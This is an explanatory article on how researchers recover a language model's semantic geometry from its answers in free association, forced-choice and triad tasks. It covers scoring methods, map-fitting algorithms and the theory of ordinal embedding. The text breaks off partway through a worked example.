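# Recovering a language model's concept associations from its answers in word games and similarity tasks

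## What it means to infer a model's concepts from its answers

A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, turns text into long lists of numbers, computes with them and turns the result back into text. Some concepts lie close together in those numbers and others far apart. Outsiders usually cannot see the numbers, but they can question the model, so psychologists and computer scientists have tried to use its answers to simple word tasks to infer how the concepts are arranged.

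When asked whether "rat" or "meow" is closer in meaning to "cat", most people pick "meow". *Cat, Rat, Meow* (Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2025) measured the internal representations of 17 models that had only been pretrained, without asking them the question in words, and found that "rat" was closer to "cat" in every one. If a model whose representations can't be inspected answers "rat", its representations may show the same pattern. The answer could also come from a tendency to pick the first option, or from how the model interpreted the question.

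*Disentangling Similarity and Relatedness in Topic Models* (2026), a study that scores word pairs with a language model, distinguishes taxonomic similarity from thematic relatedness. Taxonomic similarity holds between things that are of the same type or share defining properties, such as a cat and a rat. Thematic relatedness holds between things that typically go together, such as a cat and a meow. If a model is asked whether "rat" or "meow" is closer in meaning to "cat", either answer is reasonable, because "closer in meaning" could refer to either relation. The answer therefore reflects how the model interprets the question as well as what concepts it has.

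### From words to numbers and back

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each. At first, the list for "cat" is the same in every sentence. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes information from earlier tokens into a token's list, transforms the result, and adds it to the original list. A token's list after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) compares the answers of eight open models with the models' own hidden states. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers.

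After its final layer, the model converts the last token's hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Near zero, the software almost always picks the most likely token, and at higher values it picks other tokens more often.

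"Cat" has no single hidden state, because the state depends on the layer and on the text before the word. Any map of a model's concepts therefore reflects a choice of layer and context, whether or not that choice is stated. Linhardt and colleagues gave their models each word alone, but the arrangement of words still changed a good deal from layer to layer. The result for "rat" comes from the layer of each model that agreed best with people overall. Schiekiera and colleagues took each word's hidden states from a short prompt asking for its meaning, from the instructions for their word tasks, and from 50 ordinary sentences, averaging across the sentences.

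To say how close two hidden states are, researchers mostly use cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two lists of numbers treated as arrows:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the products; the bottom divides by the lengths of the two arrows. The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Take three invented hidden states of only three numbers each: cat = (2, 2, 1), rat = (2, 1, 2) and meow = (1, 2, −2). Each arrow has length 3. For cat and rat the products add up to 4 + 2 + 2 = 8, and 8 divided by 9 is 0.89. For cat and meow the sum is 4, which gives 0.44, and for rat and meow it is 0. Set out in a table, these values form a similarity matrix:

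| | cat | rat | meow |
|---|---|---|---|
| **cat** | 1 | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| **rat** | 0.89 | 1 | 0 |
| **meow** | 0.44 | 0 | 1 |

The table is symmetric and its diagonal is always 1, so three words give three informative entries. The 5,000 nouns that Schiekiera and colleagues used give about 12.5 million. Researchers call the pattern of which words are close together and which are far apart in such a table a semantic geometry.

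The individual values are less reliable than the pattern. In real models, the hidden states lie in a narrow cone, so almost any two words look similar. Both research teams corrected for this by subtracting the average hidden state from every word's hidden state before computing cosines. Doing the same in the invented three-word example lowers the cosine between "cat" and "rat" from 0.89 to 0.67, and between "cat" and "meow" from 0.44 to −0.83. "Rat" is still closer to "cat" than "meow" is, but a cosine of 0.44 means little on its own.

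An experimenter can fill in the same kind of table from a model's answers, for instance by giving a pair of words a high value when the model gives similar associations for both. The question is how closely this table resembles one made from hidden states.

### What outsiders can see of a closed model

An auditor can have different degrees of access to a model. The fullest is access to the weights, the numbers set during training that determine what each layer does. With the weights, an auditor can run the model, read every hidden state, and change one to see what happens. A developer could also let an auditor read hidden states without handing over the weights. The next level down is access to token probabilities. Asked about the cat, the model might return 0.7 for "rat" and 0.3 for "meow", which shows that "meow" was a fairly close second. An auditor with access only to text would see just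 the word "rat".

In July 2025, Dong (2025) announced in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* that Google's Gemini would provide token probabilities, which let developers see the most likely alternatives to each word the model chose. In August 2026, a developer, J_Kvt, asked on Google's forum why the newer models no longer provided them (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*). The reply was that this was intentional and applied to the whole Gemini 3 series.

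OpenAI's top models are similarly closed. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, tells developers to remove requests for token probabilities and any temperature setting whenever a model reasons before it answers. Developers cannot switch reasoning off on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, though they can on smaller models such as GPT-6 Luna. For Claude, Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists token probabilities among the fields that its interface for OpenAI-style requests ignores, and AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives a fixed temperature of 1.0 for that model on Amazon's cloud service. None of these interfaces offers hidden states. In practice, someone studying these models from outside in 2026 works with text.

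When a company does not disclose its model's answer probabilities, an auditor can estimate those of likely answers by repeating the question at a temperature above zero, where each reply is a new draw. The share of replies that say "rat", for example, estimates the probability of that answer. If the true probability is 0.7, the estimate from a hundred replies will typically be within about 0.05 of it, and four hundred replies will halve the error. Unlikely answers require many more replies. A word with a probability of one in a thousand will not appear at all in about nine out of ten runs of a hundred replies, and such weak associations may be exactly what the auditor is looking for.

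Models whose reasoning cannot be turned off pose a further problem, which repeating the question does not solve. Such a model writes text for itself before it replies, and outsiders see at most a summary of that text. Its answer may then result from deliberation about what the task requires, rather than being the first word to come up.

The answers also depend on how the model was trained. In its first stage of training, a model learns only to predict the next token in a vast body of text. Instruction tuning then teaches it to treat text as a request and carry it out. Word tasks hardly work without this stage, because a model that only continues text may follow the question with more questions. Even after instruction tuning, four small models that Linhardt and colleagues tested almost never replied in the requested format. The tuning also changes hidden states, in some model families enough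 to bring them visibly closer to human judgments of similarity. Developers also use the later stages of training to teach caution on sensitive subjects. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, compare the result to a familiar problem in psychology, where participants give the answer that the experimenter seems to want or that is socially acceptable.

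### Word association in psychology

For most of its history, psychology had no way to look inside the mind. One of its oldest ways around this problem is free association, in which a person hears or reads a cue word and names whatever comes to mind. Ludueña, Djalali Behzad and Gros (2013), in *Exploration in Free Word Association Networks*, trace the method to experiments that the English scientist Francis Galton performed on himself and published in 1879.

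Carl Jung, as a young psychiatrist in Zurich, used the task to detect things people were keeping back, knowingly or not. He timed each reply and took a long delay or an odd response as a sign that the cue had touched on one of them. He tried this on people suspected of theft, mixing words for details of the crime with neutral ones. To choose the crime-related words, the examiner needed a theory of the crime in advance.

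In 1910, Grace Kent and Aaron Rosanoff made the method statistical in the United States by publishing the replies of 1,000 people to the same 100 words, so that a clinician could look up whether a reply was common or rare. Later collections follow the same plan but are larger. The South Florida norms, which Ludueña and colleagues used, draw on about 6,000 people and some 5,000 words. The Small World of Words project now collects associations in 20 languages. *The "Small World of Words" German Free-Association Norms* (Aeschbach, Mata and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,877 cue words and 868,814 responses from about 22,000 volunteers, who typed the first three words each cue brought to mind. For example, one volunteer answered *Kälte* (cold) with words for wetness and winter.

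Aeschbach and colleagues checked these norms against other tasks to see whether they reflected more than the game itself. The associations predicted how quickly people recognise a string of letters as a word and how related they judge two words to be. This is decent evidence that the replies come from something more lasting than a passing mood, though it doesn't show what form that something takes in people's minds.

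All this work relies on the same inference, which Schiekiera and colleagues carry over from people to language models. Nobody can observe how a speaker stores the meaning of "dog", but the stored meaning limits the speaker's replies, so "cat", "leash" and "bark" are likely and "parliament" is not. A researcher collects many replies to many cues and infers that two cues have similar stored meanings if they draw similar replies. Researchers have nothing to check this inference against in people, but with an open model they can compute the hidden-state matrix and compare.

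Reaction time was long the best evidence of distance in human memory, but it does not measure distance between concepts in a language model. People confirm "a canary can sing" faster than "a canary can fly", and the usual explanation, which Ku and colleagues relate, is that the second statement takes two steps, from canary to bird and from bird to flying. A language model passes every token through the same stack of layers, so the time it needs for a one-word reply does not depend on how closely the concepts are linked. However, an experimenter can give a model the same cue hundreds of times in fresh conversations, so that earlier replies do not affect later ones. The variation in these replies comes from random sampling of tokens, whereas in the German norms it mostly reflects differences among people.

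### What an answer is evidence of

Discussions of a model's concepts tend to conflate the relations between concepts expressed in its answers, the closeness of those concepts in its hidden states, and the causes of its behaviour.

The associations a model states can be read directly from its replies, but they vary with how the question is asked. Ku and colleagues describe a test in which GPT-4 had to pair words with one of two names. It tended to pair "home" and "wedding" with Julia, and "management" and "salary" with Ben. When it was asked directly whether women are bad at management, its reply warned against stereotypes. Ku and colleagues suspect that the indirect test gets closer to the model's internal associations, because training has made its direct statements more guarded. That is plausible, but both results come from the model's answers, and only its hidden states could have shown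 which is closer to the internal associations. Those were not available because GPT-4 is a closed model.

Reading hidden states avoids part of this problem. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (2025) points out that a model may get a question wrong because of the demands of the task, even when it has the relevant information internally. But closeness between hidden states is a limited measure, and the same study allows that they may hold information in a form that simple measures miss. For example, a model's hidden state for "cat" could be closer to "rat" than to "meow", yet the model could still complete "The cat said" with "meow" every time. The association with "meow" would then affect the model's text even though cosine similarity ranks it second.

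A similarity matrix alone cannot show what causes a model's behaviour, because two words may have similar hidden states at some layer without any later layer using that similarity. Researchers can test for causes by changing the hidden states themselves. In activation patching, for example, they save the hidden state that a model computes for "cat", run the model on the same question with "dog" in its place, replace the state for "dog" with the saved one, and check whether the answer changes. Schiekiera and colleagues call their own results correlational for this reason, and propose altering internal activations to see whether the model's word choices shift as predicted.

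Such an experiment requires access to the model's weights. With a closed model, an auditor can change the prompt and test whether the associations found in a word task also predict what the model does in another task, such as recommending people for jobs. If they predict it well, the associations are useful to know, whatever the hidden states look like. But the auditor still wouldn't know whether the associations caused the recommendations or both came from something else in the model.

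## How answers are turned into a map of concepts

To build a similarity matrix from a model's answers, a researcher chooses a task and a rule for turning the answers into numbers. Both choices affect the map, sometimes as much as the model does.

### The tasks

Free association is the least restrictive task. In *The "LLM World of Words" English free association norms*, Abramski, Improta and colleagues (2024) gave three models, Mistral, Llama 3 and Claude Haiku, about 12,000 English cue words from the Small World of Words project. According to *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (2026), which reuses the data, the models were prompted to write the first three words they associated with each cue, and each model answered every cue 100 times. Schiekiera and colleagues asked for five words, ordered by how quickly they come to mind, and ran each cue 126 times.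 Researchers then count how often each word is given in response to each cue.

In free association, the respondent may answer with any word that is related to the cue in any way. In *A Computational Model to Disentangle Semantic Information Embedded in Word Association Norms*, Borge and Arenas (2008) compared people's free associations with the features people list for things. Many people answered "mice" with "cheese", although mice and cheese have few features in common. Other replies linked "broom" with "floor" and "bus" with "train". A count of replies mixes these relations, and the reply "cheese" alone doesn't show which one produced it.

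Forced choice restricts the model's answers to a given list. Schiekiera and colleagues showed a model a cue and 16 candidate words and told it to pick the two most similar or closely related to the cue. That wording covers both taxonomic similarity and thematic relatedness, as does the prompt's sample answer, which pairs "dog" with "cat" and "leash". For each cue, they shuffled the other 4,999 nouns into 313 lists, so that every noun appeared with the cue exactly once. The raw data for a cue are a row of ones (picked) and zeros (not picked). The model can choose words for different reasons, but it must pick two from every list even if nothing fits. About one noun in eight therefore gets a one, and some of those are picked only because the other words on the list fit even less well.

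Pairwise rating is the most direct task. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, asked for a rating from 1 (extremely dissimilar) to 7 (extremely similar) for each of the 435 pairs that can be formed from 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians. The ratings go straight into the similarity matrix. Respondents can use the scale differently, so one might keep 7 for near-synonyms while another gives it to any two reptiles. The number of ratings also grows quickly as concepts are added, because every pair needs its own.

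In feature listing, the respondent describes one thing at a time. Suresh and colleagues asked GPT-3, then a leading model, to list the features of each of their 30 things five times. They split the replies into 580 distinct features and made a table with things as rows and features as columns. The lists filled only 786 of its 17,400 cells. A respondent who mentions a crocodile's teeth may not mention an alligator's. Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues (2022), in *VICE*, note that people may even mention that something lives in Florida but not that it is an animal. So Suresh and colleagues added a verification step, in which GPT-3 answered yes or no for every combination of thing and feature, such as whether an alligator has wheels. This raised the number of filled cells to 7,845. However, a model that leans towards yes will make all the things look more alike.

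In a triadic comparison, the respondent sees three items, such as a suit, a flamingo and a car (an example from Muttenthaler and colleagues). In the odd-one-out form, the respondent picks the item that doesn't belong, which leaves the other two as the most similar pair. In the anchored form, one item is the reference and the respondent says which of the other two is closer to it. One odd-one-out answer implies two anchored answers. If the car is the odd one out, the suit is closer to the flamingo than to the car, and the flamingo is closer to the suit than to the car. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, put anchored questions to 77 open models and told them to reply with only the item's name. The raw data are a list of triads with the choice made in each.

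In triads, respondents don't use a rating scale, but they still choose the basis of comparison, and the third item influences that choice. In *Core dimensions of human material perception*, people judged chrome similar to moonstone when the alternative was paper, and dissimilar when it was tin. Averaging over many third items evens out their influence. Researchers can also narrow the basis of comparison with instructions. *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* asked in separate conditions about appearance, about concept and use, and about where people would find the items together. When Tamuz, Liu and colleagues (2011), in *Adaptively Learning the Crowd Kernel*, asked people simply which item was more similar, some complained and asked what "similar" meant. For neckties, they instead asked which tie would be the best substitute for one that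 was out of stock. They had only anecdotal evidence that such wording helps.

Some triads have no sensible answer. *Measuring Human-perceived Similarity in Heterogeneous Collections* (2018) criticises the method of Tamuz and colleagues for not allowing replies such as "neither" or "I don't know". One of Suresh and colleagues' questions was whether a caiman or a tortoise is more similar to an anvil. Three of the four models whose replies they print chose the caiman and one chose the tortoise, but these choices are probably weak evidence of how any of the models represents anvils.

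### Scoring associations

Free association and forced choice both produce a cue-response count matrix, with a row for each cue, a column for each possible reply, and in each cell the number of times that reply followed that cue. Take three invented cues with ten replies each:

| | pet | bark | nail |
|---|---|---|---|
| **dog** | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| **cat** | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| **hammer** | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The simplest score is the cosine between two rows, calculated with the same formula as for hidden states. The products for dog and cat add up to 48, and their rows have lengths of 7.21 and 8.25, so the cosine is 0.81. The cosine for cat and hammer is 0.24, because both cues drew the reply "nail". Dog and hammer share no replies, so their cosine is 0. The cosine doesn't measure whether either cue brings up the other, so "mice" and "cheese" could score low even if each were the most common reply to the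 other.

Raw counts give a lot of weight to replies that are common everywhere. Most researchers who work with such matrices therefore reweight them first, and a usual choice is positive pointwise mutual information, or PPMI:

$$\mathrm{PPMI}(i,j) = \max\left(0,\ \log \frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}\right)$$

Here P(i,j) is the share of all replies that are word j in answer to cue i, P(i) is the share that answer cue i, and P(j) is the share that are word j. The fraction is the actual count of reply j to cue i divided by the count expected if replies did not depend on the cue. Its logarithm is positive when the reply is more common than expected and negative when it is less common. PPMI replaces the negative values with 0.

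In the example, 14 of the 30 replies are "pet", so ten replies to any cue should include about 4.7 of them. Dog has 6, which is 1.29 times as many, and the base-2 logarithm of 1.29 is 0.36. Dog also has 4 "bark" replies, three times the expected 1.3, which gives a logarithm of 1.58. Cat has 2 "nail" replies, half the expected 4, so the logarithm is negative and that cell becomes 0.

| | pet | bark | nail |
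|---|---|---|---|
| **dog** | 0.36 | 1.58 | 0 |
| **cat** | 0.78 | 0 | 0 |
| **hammer** | 0 | 0 | 1.32 |

The cosine between dog and cat is now about 0.22, and between cat and hammer it is 0. (Changing the base of the logarithm would multiply every cell by the same number and leave the cosines unchanged.) The replies are the same as before, but dog and cat are now much less similar. The raw counts make them similar because people keep both as pets. PPMI gives less weight to "pet", which is a common reply, and more to "bark", which applies only to dogs.

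PPMI also makes each similarity depend on the other words in the study. Suppose the researcher adds the cue "hamster" and all ten replies to it are "pet". Then 24 of the 40 replies are "pet", dog's six are exactly the number expected by chance, and the similarity of dog and cat falls to 0. The raw cosine stays at 0.81. One cue among 5,000 would hardly matter, but a vocabulary made up mostly of animals would have the same effect. Schiekiera and colleagues went back to raw counts when they tested predictions about words they had set aside, because with PPMI, totals from those words would have affected the scores.

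The effect of the scoring rule depends on the task. Schiekiera and colleagues found that their forced-choice maps matched the models' hidden states about equally well with raw counts and with PPMI. The free-association maps matched better after PPMI, and also after singular value decomposition, a technique that compresses the thousands of columns into a few hundred. The free-association matrices are very sparse. They had about 18,600 columns per model on average, but a typical cue drew only 22 different words in 630 replies. Two rows therefore often share only a handful of columns, so the weight of each shared column matters more when the rows are compared.

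### From triads to a map

The simplest score for odd-one-out answers, used in *From photos to sketches*, is how often the respondent kept two items together, as a share of the trials that included both. This works when every pair comes up often. But 30 items make 4,060 possible triads and 1,854 items make over a billion, so researchers usually ask about a small fraction of the triads and fit a map that predicts the answers to the rest. The map gives each item a position in a space, and the fitting algorithm adjusts the positions to make the observed answers as probable as possible. This requires an assumption about how the distances between items determine the probability of each answer.

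Tamuz and colleagues made one for anchored triads. Write δ(a,b) for the squared distance between items a and b. The probability that a respondent finds a more similar to b than to c is then

$$p = \frac{\mu + \delta(a,c)}{2\mu + \delta(a,b) + \delta(a,c)}$$

If δ(a,b) is 1, δ(a,c) is 3 and μ is 0.5, the probability is 3.5 divided by 5, or 0.7. Without μ, only the ratio of the two distances would matter, so the whole map could shrink or grow without changing any prediction, which would make the fitting unstable. Tamuz and colleagues therefore added the small constant μ, which treats every item as at least slightly unlike all others, and placed all points at distance 1 from the origin.

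The crowd-kernel loss is the average of log(1/p) over all answers, where p is the probability the map gave to the answer the respondent chose. In the example, the expected answer adds 0.36 to the total (with natural logarithms) and the unexpected one adds 1.20. The algorithm starts from random positions and moves the points step by step to lower the loss. In principle it could get stuck in a poor arrangement, but Tamuz and colleagues prove that a closely related procedure predicts about as well as the best possible map if respondents choose according to the formula. They also used the unfinished map to pick the most informative next question, so they needed many fewer answers.

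The axes of a crowd-kernel map have no meaning of their own, because turning the map around leaves all distances as they were. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) introduced a method whose axes people can name, Sparse Positive Similarity Embedding or SPoSE. It gives each item a list of numbers, none of them negative, and takes the similarity of two items to be the product of their lists, multiplied entry by entry and added up. The probability that a respondent keeps i and j together and rejects k is

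$$p = \frac{e^{x_i \cdot x_j}}{e^{x_i \cdot x_j} + e^{x_i \cdot x_k} + e^{x_j \cdot x_k}}$$

Suppose one dimension stands for animals and another for tools, and dog is (2, 0), cat is (1.5, 0) and hammer is (0, 1). The product for dog and cat is 3 and the products for the other two pairs are 0, so hammer is the odd one out with a probability of 0.91.

SPoSE fits the numbers with a penalty proportional to their sum, which pushes most of them to zero. Each item then has a few properties and lacks the rest, much as people describe things. The axes are fixed because rotating the map would either make some numbers negative, which SPoSE does not allow, or increase the penalty. When people looked at which objects scored high on a dimension, they could label it coherently, for example as "animate" or "made of metal". In *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets*, the researchers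 started with 90 random dimensions and chose the penalty strength by testing on set-aside answers. After fitting, they deleted every dimension on which no object reached 0.1.

Muttenthaler and colleagues object that this cut-off is arbitrary and that the penalty shrinks large, important numbers along with small ones. Their successor method, VICE, calculates choice probabilities as SPoSE does but estimates a mean and a margin of uncertainty for every number in the map. To predict a choice, it draws many versions of the map from these estimates, sets negative numbers to zero, and averages the resulting probabilities. VICE also starts from a different assumption, called a spike-and-slab prior, that most numbers are very near zero while the rest may be any moderate size. After fitting, it keeps a dimension only if more than five objects each have at least a 95% probability of a value above zero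 on it. VICE predicts people's choices at least as well as SPoSE, and its results agree more closely across runs from different starting points.

SPoSE is still in use. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026), which studies models that handle images as well as text, takes its human reference map from it. But the number of dimensions SPoSE finds depends partly on the method, so it shouldn't be read as the number of ways people compare objects. *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026) fitted a new method to the same 4.7 million human choices as an earlier SPoSE map. The new method needed 35 dimensions where SPoSE had 66, and it predicted new choices almost as well (63.97% against 64.12%).

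### Testing and comparing maps

Those percentages come from held-out answers. Before fitting the map, the researcher sets aside some of the answers, typically 10 or 20%, and afterwards checks how many of them the map predicts. This guards against a map with so many dimensions that it merely memorises the answers used to fit it. Guessing gets a third of odd-one-out questions right and half of anchored ones. The upper limit is below 100% because people disagree with one another. The map that Suresh and colleagues fitted to people's anchored answers predicted 75% of the held-out ones. Two people also agreed 75% of the time, so the map could hardly have done better. Their map for GPT-3 predicted 78%.

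At a temperature near zero, a model's answers hardly vary, so disagreement between respondents can't explain wrong predictions. Wrong predictions mean that the answers don't fit the map, perhaps because the model used different grounds in different triads or reacted to the order of the options. Even a perfect score would only show that the map summarises the answers well, not that it matches the model's hidden states.

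To compare two finished maps of the same words, researchers often use Procrustes alignment. Suppose one map comes from people and the other from a model. The positions can't be compared directly, since either map could be turned, shifted or enlarged without changing the pattern. The procedure therefore moves both maps to a common centre, then rotates and rescales the model's map until each word lies as close as possible to the same word on the human map. Studdiford and colleagues report the fit as

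$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{squared distances left between matching words}}{\text{squared distances of the human map's words from its centre}}$$

with both quantities summed over all words. A value of 1 means that the maps coincide, and 0.5 that half of the variation in the human map remains unexplained.

Both maps need the same number of dimensions. Suresh and colleagues used three. They turned their feature tables into maps with multidimensional scaling, which places points so that the distances between them match a table of distances as closely as possible. With 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians, two maps can get a high agreement score simply because both separate the animals from the tools, even if only one puts the gecko next to the dinosaur.

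The fitting algorithm seems to matter much less for triads than the scoring rule did for dog and cat. Studdiford and colleagues applied both SPoSE and the crowd-kernel method to the same human answers about 77 concepts, and the two maps had an R² of 0.99 after alignment.

### Practical matters with models

The right temperature depends on the task. In free association, the variation between replies is the data, and a model at temperature zero would produce the same five words 126 times, so Schiekiera and colleagues used 0.7. In forced choice, randomness would only have added noise, so they asked each question once and took the most likely reply. The same temperature produces more variety in some models than in others. At 0.7, Gemma 2 gave an average of 14 different words per cue and Rnj-1 gave 32. Part of a difference between two models' maps may therefore come from how widely each one samples.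 With closed models that fix the temperature, researchers have to accept whatever variety they get.

The order of the options can also affect a model's answer. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) offered models four empty options, and most of them favoured option C. Among older models, *SCOPE* (2025) found that the ChatGPT and Llama series favoured the first of four options and Claude 3 Haiku the last. Researchers disagree about whether an option's letter or its position causes the bias, according to *GYROval* (2026). It reports that neither telling the model that the order is random nor letting it reason first removes the bias, and that changing the order is the only remedy when a model returns only text. Word tasks usually list options without letters, but an option's position could still affect the answer.

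*CCD-Bench* (2025) balanced the positions of ten options across 2,182 dilemmas and found almost no effect of position in the pooled choices of 17 models. It attributes this to the balancing, but balancing only keeps a preference for the first slot from favouring one particular answer. It doesn't remove the preference, so the models probably had little to begin with. For an anchored triad, the simplest safeguard is to ask twice with the options swapped and treat a changed answer as a tie. The forced-choice design of Schiekiera and colleagues doesn't repeat questions this way. "Cat" appears in only one of the lists for "dog", at a random position, and if the model passes over it because of that position, the pair's score stays at zero.

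Models also give invalid answers. When Suresh and colleagues asked whether a caiman or a crocodile is more similar to a shovel, one model replied "Dangerous". In Schiekiera and colleagues' forced-choice task, 85% of first replies followed the rules, with a low of 62% for Rnj-1. The researchers restated the rules and, if that failed, tried up to five more times at a temperature of 0.5. This raised the share to 96%, and they dropped the rest. The approach is reasonable, but the repaired answers come from a different prompt and sometimes a different temperature. A model may also break the format or refuse more often on certain words, which would leave those words with the fewest answers in their rows. An auditor may care about those words, so it is worth recording the failures by word before discarding them.

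A word with several senses gets only one place on the map. In the invented example, cat and hammer came out slightly similar because "nail" was a reply to both, although a cat's nail is a claw and a hammer's is a piece of metal. PPMI removed that link, but only because the reply was rare for cats. *Mental representations of objects reflect the ways in which we interact* (2020) averaged the positions of different objects that share a noun, such as the two kinds of bat, which puts "bat" between animals and sports equipment. Studdiford and colleagues found that words with more meanings had less human-like positions in the models' maps. One likely reason is that the people had seen pictures, while the models were given only the word. Their list puts "beanbag" under furniture but defines it as a small bag for throwing in games, and a model cannot tell which one the researcher means. Writing "bat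 (animal)" would make the sense clear, but it would also give the model the category that the task is supposed to bring out.

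## What answers can and cannot determine in principle

Fitting software always produces a map of the concepts, even when the answers don't determine one. Mathematicians have shown that if the answers reflect distances between points, enough answers determine the points' positions almost completely. But those points may not be the model's hidden states, because two networks can give identical answers while arranging their hidden states differently.

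### How order fixes distance

An answer such as "cat is closer to rat than to hammer" shows which distance is smaller, but not how large either one is. Shepard's *The Analysis of Proximities* (1962) described a computer program that recovers distances from order alone. The program takes one number for each pair of items and assumes only that these numbers consistently rise or consistently fall as distance increases.

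This works because adding points increases the number of constraints faster than the number of unknowns. Ten points on a flat map have 20 coordinates but 45 distances, and moving any point far enough will change the order of two distances and contradict an answer. *Low-Dimensional Embedding using Adaptively Selected Ordinal Data* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) cites earlier work in which as few as 10 or 15 points in two dimensions could hardly be moved without such a contradiction. The answers still can't determine the map's position, orientation or size, or whether it is mirrored.

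Shepard later argued that the answers determine the map except for shifts, rotations, reflections and changes of scale. *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Multidimensional Scaling, Including Internal Unfolding and External Unfolding* (Arias-Castro, Berenfeld and Kane, 2023) retraces his reasoning. Suppose the items fill the whole space and two maps agree with every answer. Items equally far from "cat" on one map must also be equally far from it on the other, so every sphere on the first map becomes a sphere on the second. Only two kinds of transformation do this. One kind shifts, rotates, reflects and resizes the map, and the other also turns space inside out around some sphere. Turning space inside out would change the order of distances, so only the first kind is possible.

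Much later, Kleindessner and Luxburg proved in *Uniqueness of Ordinal Embedding* (2014) that the order of all distances is enough to approximately reconstruct a large finite set of points. Their proof used comparisons between any two pairs, such as whether cat and rat are closer than hammer and nail. *Some theory for ordinal embedding* (Arias-Castro, 2015) extended the result to comparisons among three items, as in triadic tasks.

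The approximation can be rough. *Convergence rates for ordinal embedding* (2019) gives a bound for items on a line of length 1. If every spot on the line lies within a distance α of some item, then two maps that agree on every triad differ, once aligned, by less than

$$2\alpha\left(\log_2\frac{1}{\alpha} + \frac{3}{2}\right)$$

With 51 evenly spaced items, α is 0.01 and the bound is 0.16, about a sixth of the line. With 501 items, the bound is 0.023. The true differences may be smaller than these bounds, but concepts are not evenly spaced. If 15 tools and 15 reptiles form two tight clusters, moving the clusters further apart will change few of the answers, so the answers give little information about the size of the gap.

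The theorems also assume that the items are points in a space with a known number of dimensions. Jamieson and Nowak point out that with as many dimensions as items, a map can satisfy essentially any set of answers, so a good fit is then no evidence that the map is right. Most methods require the researcher to choose the number of dimensions in advance. *LORE* (2026) introduces a method that estimates both the number of dimensions and the positions from the answers.

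### How many answers it takes

The answer to a "closer than" question can at best halve the remaining possibilities. Suppose ten items have known positions on a line, and a researcher wants to place an eleventh by finding how the ten rank by distance from it. Ten items can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways, which would take 22 questions to tell apart. But on a line, the ranking changes only where the new item crosses the midpoint between two old ones. The 45 midpoints cut the line into 46 pieces, so only 46 rankings are possible and six well-chosen questions are enough.

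In d dimensions, the number of possible rankings of k items grows roughly as k to the power 2d, so the number of questions needed to place each new item grows as d·log k. Summing over n items, Jamieson and Nowak prove that a complete map needs at least on the order of n·d·log n answers. They conjecture that this many answers are enough if the questions are well chosen, and their simulations with up to 30 items in up to three dimensions fit the conjecture.

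Questions picked at random are much less efficient if the map has to get every comparison right. Jamieson and Nowak prove that the number needed grows as n³, which means asking nearly every possible question, because a few particular questions determine each item's position and a random draw is likely to miss some of them. Random questions are good enough for an approximate map. Jain, Jamieson and Nowak (2016), in *Finite Sample Prediction and Recovery Bounds for Ordinal Embedding*, allow for wrong answers, as long as the right answer to each question is the more likely one and errors are independent. Their bound on the extra prediction error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of answers, so four times as many answers halve it. The number of answers needed for a given accuracy grows as n·d·log n.

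Studdiford and colleagues used a rule of this kind to plan their study of 77 models. For 128 concepts in 30 dimensions, with logarithms to base 2, it gives

$$128 \times 30 \times \log_2 128 = 128 \times 30 \times 7 = 26{,}880$$

The researchers collected each model's answers to 35,000 randomly chosen questions, about 3% of the 1,024,128 possible. They set aside a fifth of the answers for testing and fitted the map to the remaining 28,000.

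The theory describes how the number of answers needed grows, but only up to an unknown constant factor, so 26,880 is a rough planning figure. It is also based on 30 dimensions, the number that captured over 95% of the variation in the human map, and a model might separate concepts along more. The 128 hidden states can spread over at most 127 dimensions, for which the same rule gives about 114,000 answers. For 5,000 nouns in 30 dimensions, it gives about 1.8 million.

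Inconsistent answers can be useful. Jain and colleagues prove that a researcher who knows how the probability of an answer depends on the distances can recover the distances themselves, not just their order, from enough answers, provided there are more than d + 2 items. Under one common rule for this dependence, a respondent who picks "rat" over "hammer" 73% of the time places "rat" closer by 1 unit of squared distance, and one who picks it 95% of the time places it closer by about 3. An auditor could estimate such percentages for a closed model by repeating questions. But the auditor would have to assume the rule, as anyone who fits a map with the crowd-kernel loss does. The proof also requires independent errors, and a model's tendency to pick the first option violates that condition.

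### The same answers from different hidden states

A map recovered in this way shows the distances that produced the answers. Whether these are distances between hidden states depends on how the model gets from its hidden states to its answers, as a very simple network shows. The network multiplies an input x by a table of weights W₁ to get a hidden state h, and multiplies h by a second table W₂ to get the output y:

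$$h = W_1 x, \qquad y = W_2 h = W_2 W_1 x$$

Now take any matrix M that has an inverse, which is a second matrix M⁻¹ that undoes the first. Replace W₁ with MW₁ and W₂ with W₂M⁻¹. The output becomes

$$W_2 M^{-1} M W_1 x = W_2 W_1 x$$

The output is unchanged for every possible input, so nobody can distinguish the two networks from their answers. But each hidden state has changed from h to Mh, which also changes the angles between hidden states unless M only rotates, reflects or uniformly scales them.

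For example, suppose M keeps the first number of each hidden state the same and triples the second. To compensate, the second table of weights changes from (2, 1) to (2, ⅓).

| | Hidden state | Hidden state after M | Output in both cases |
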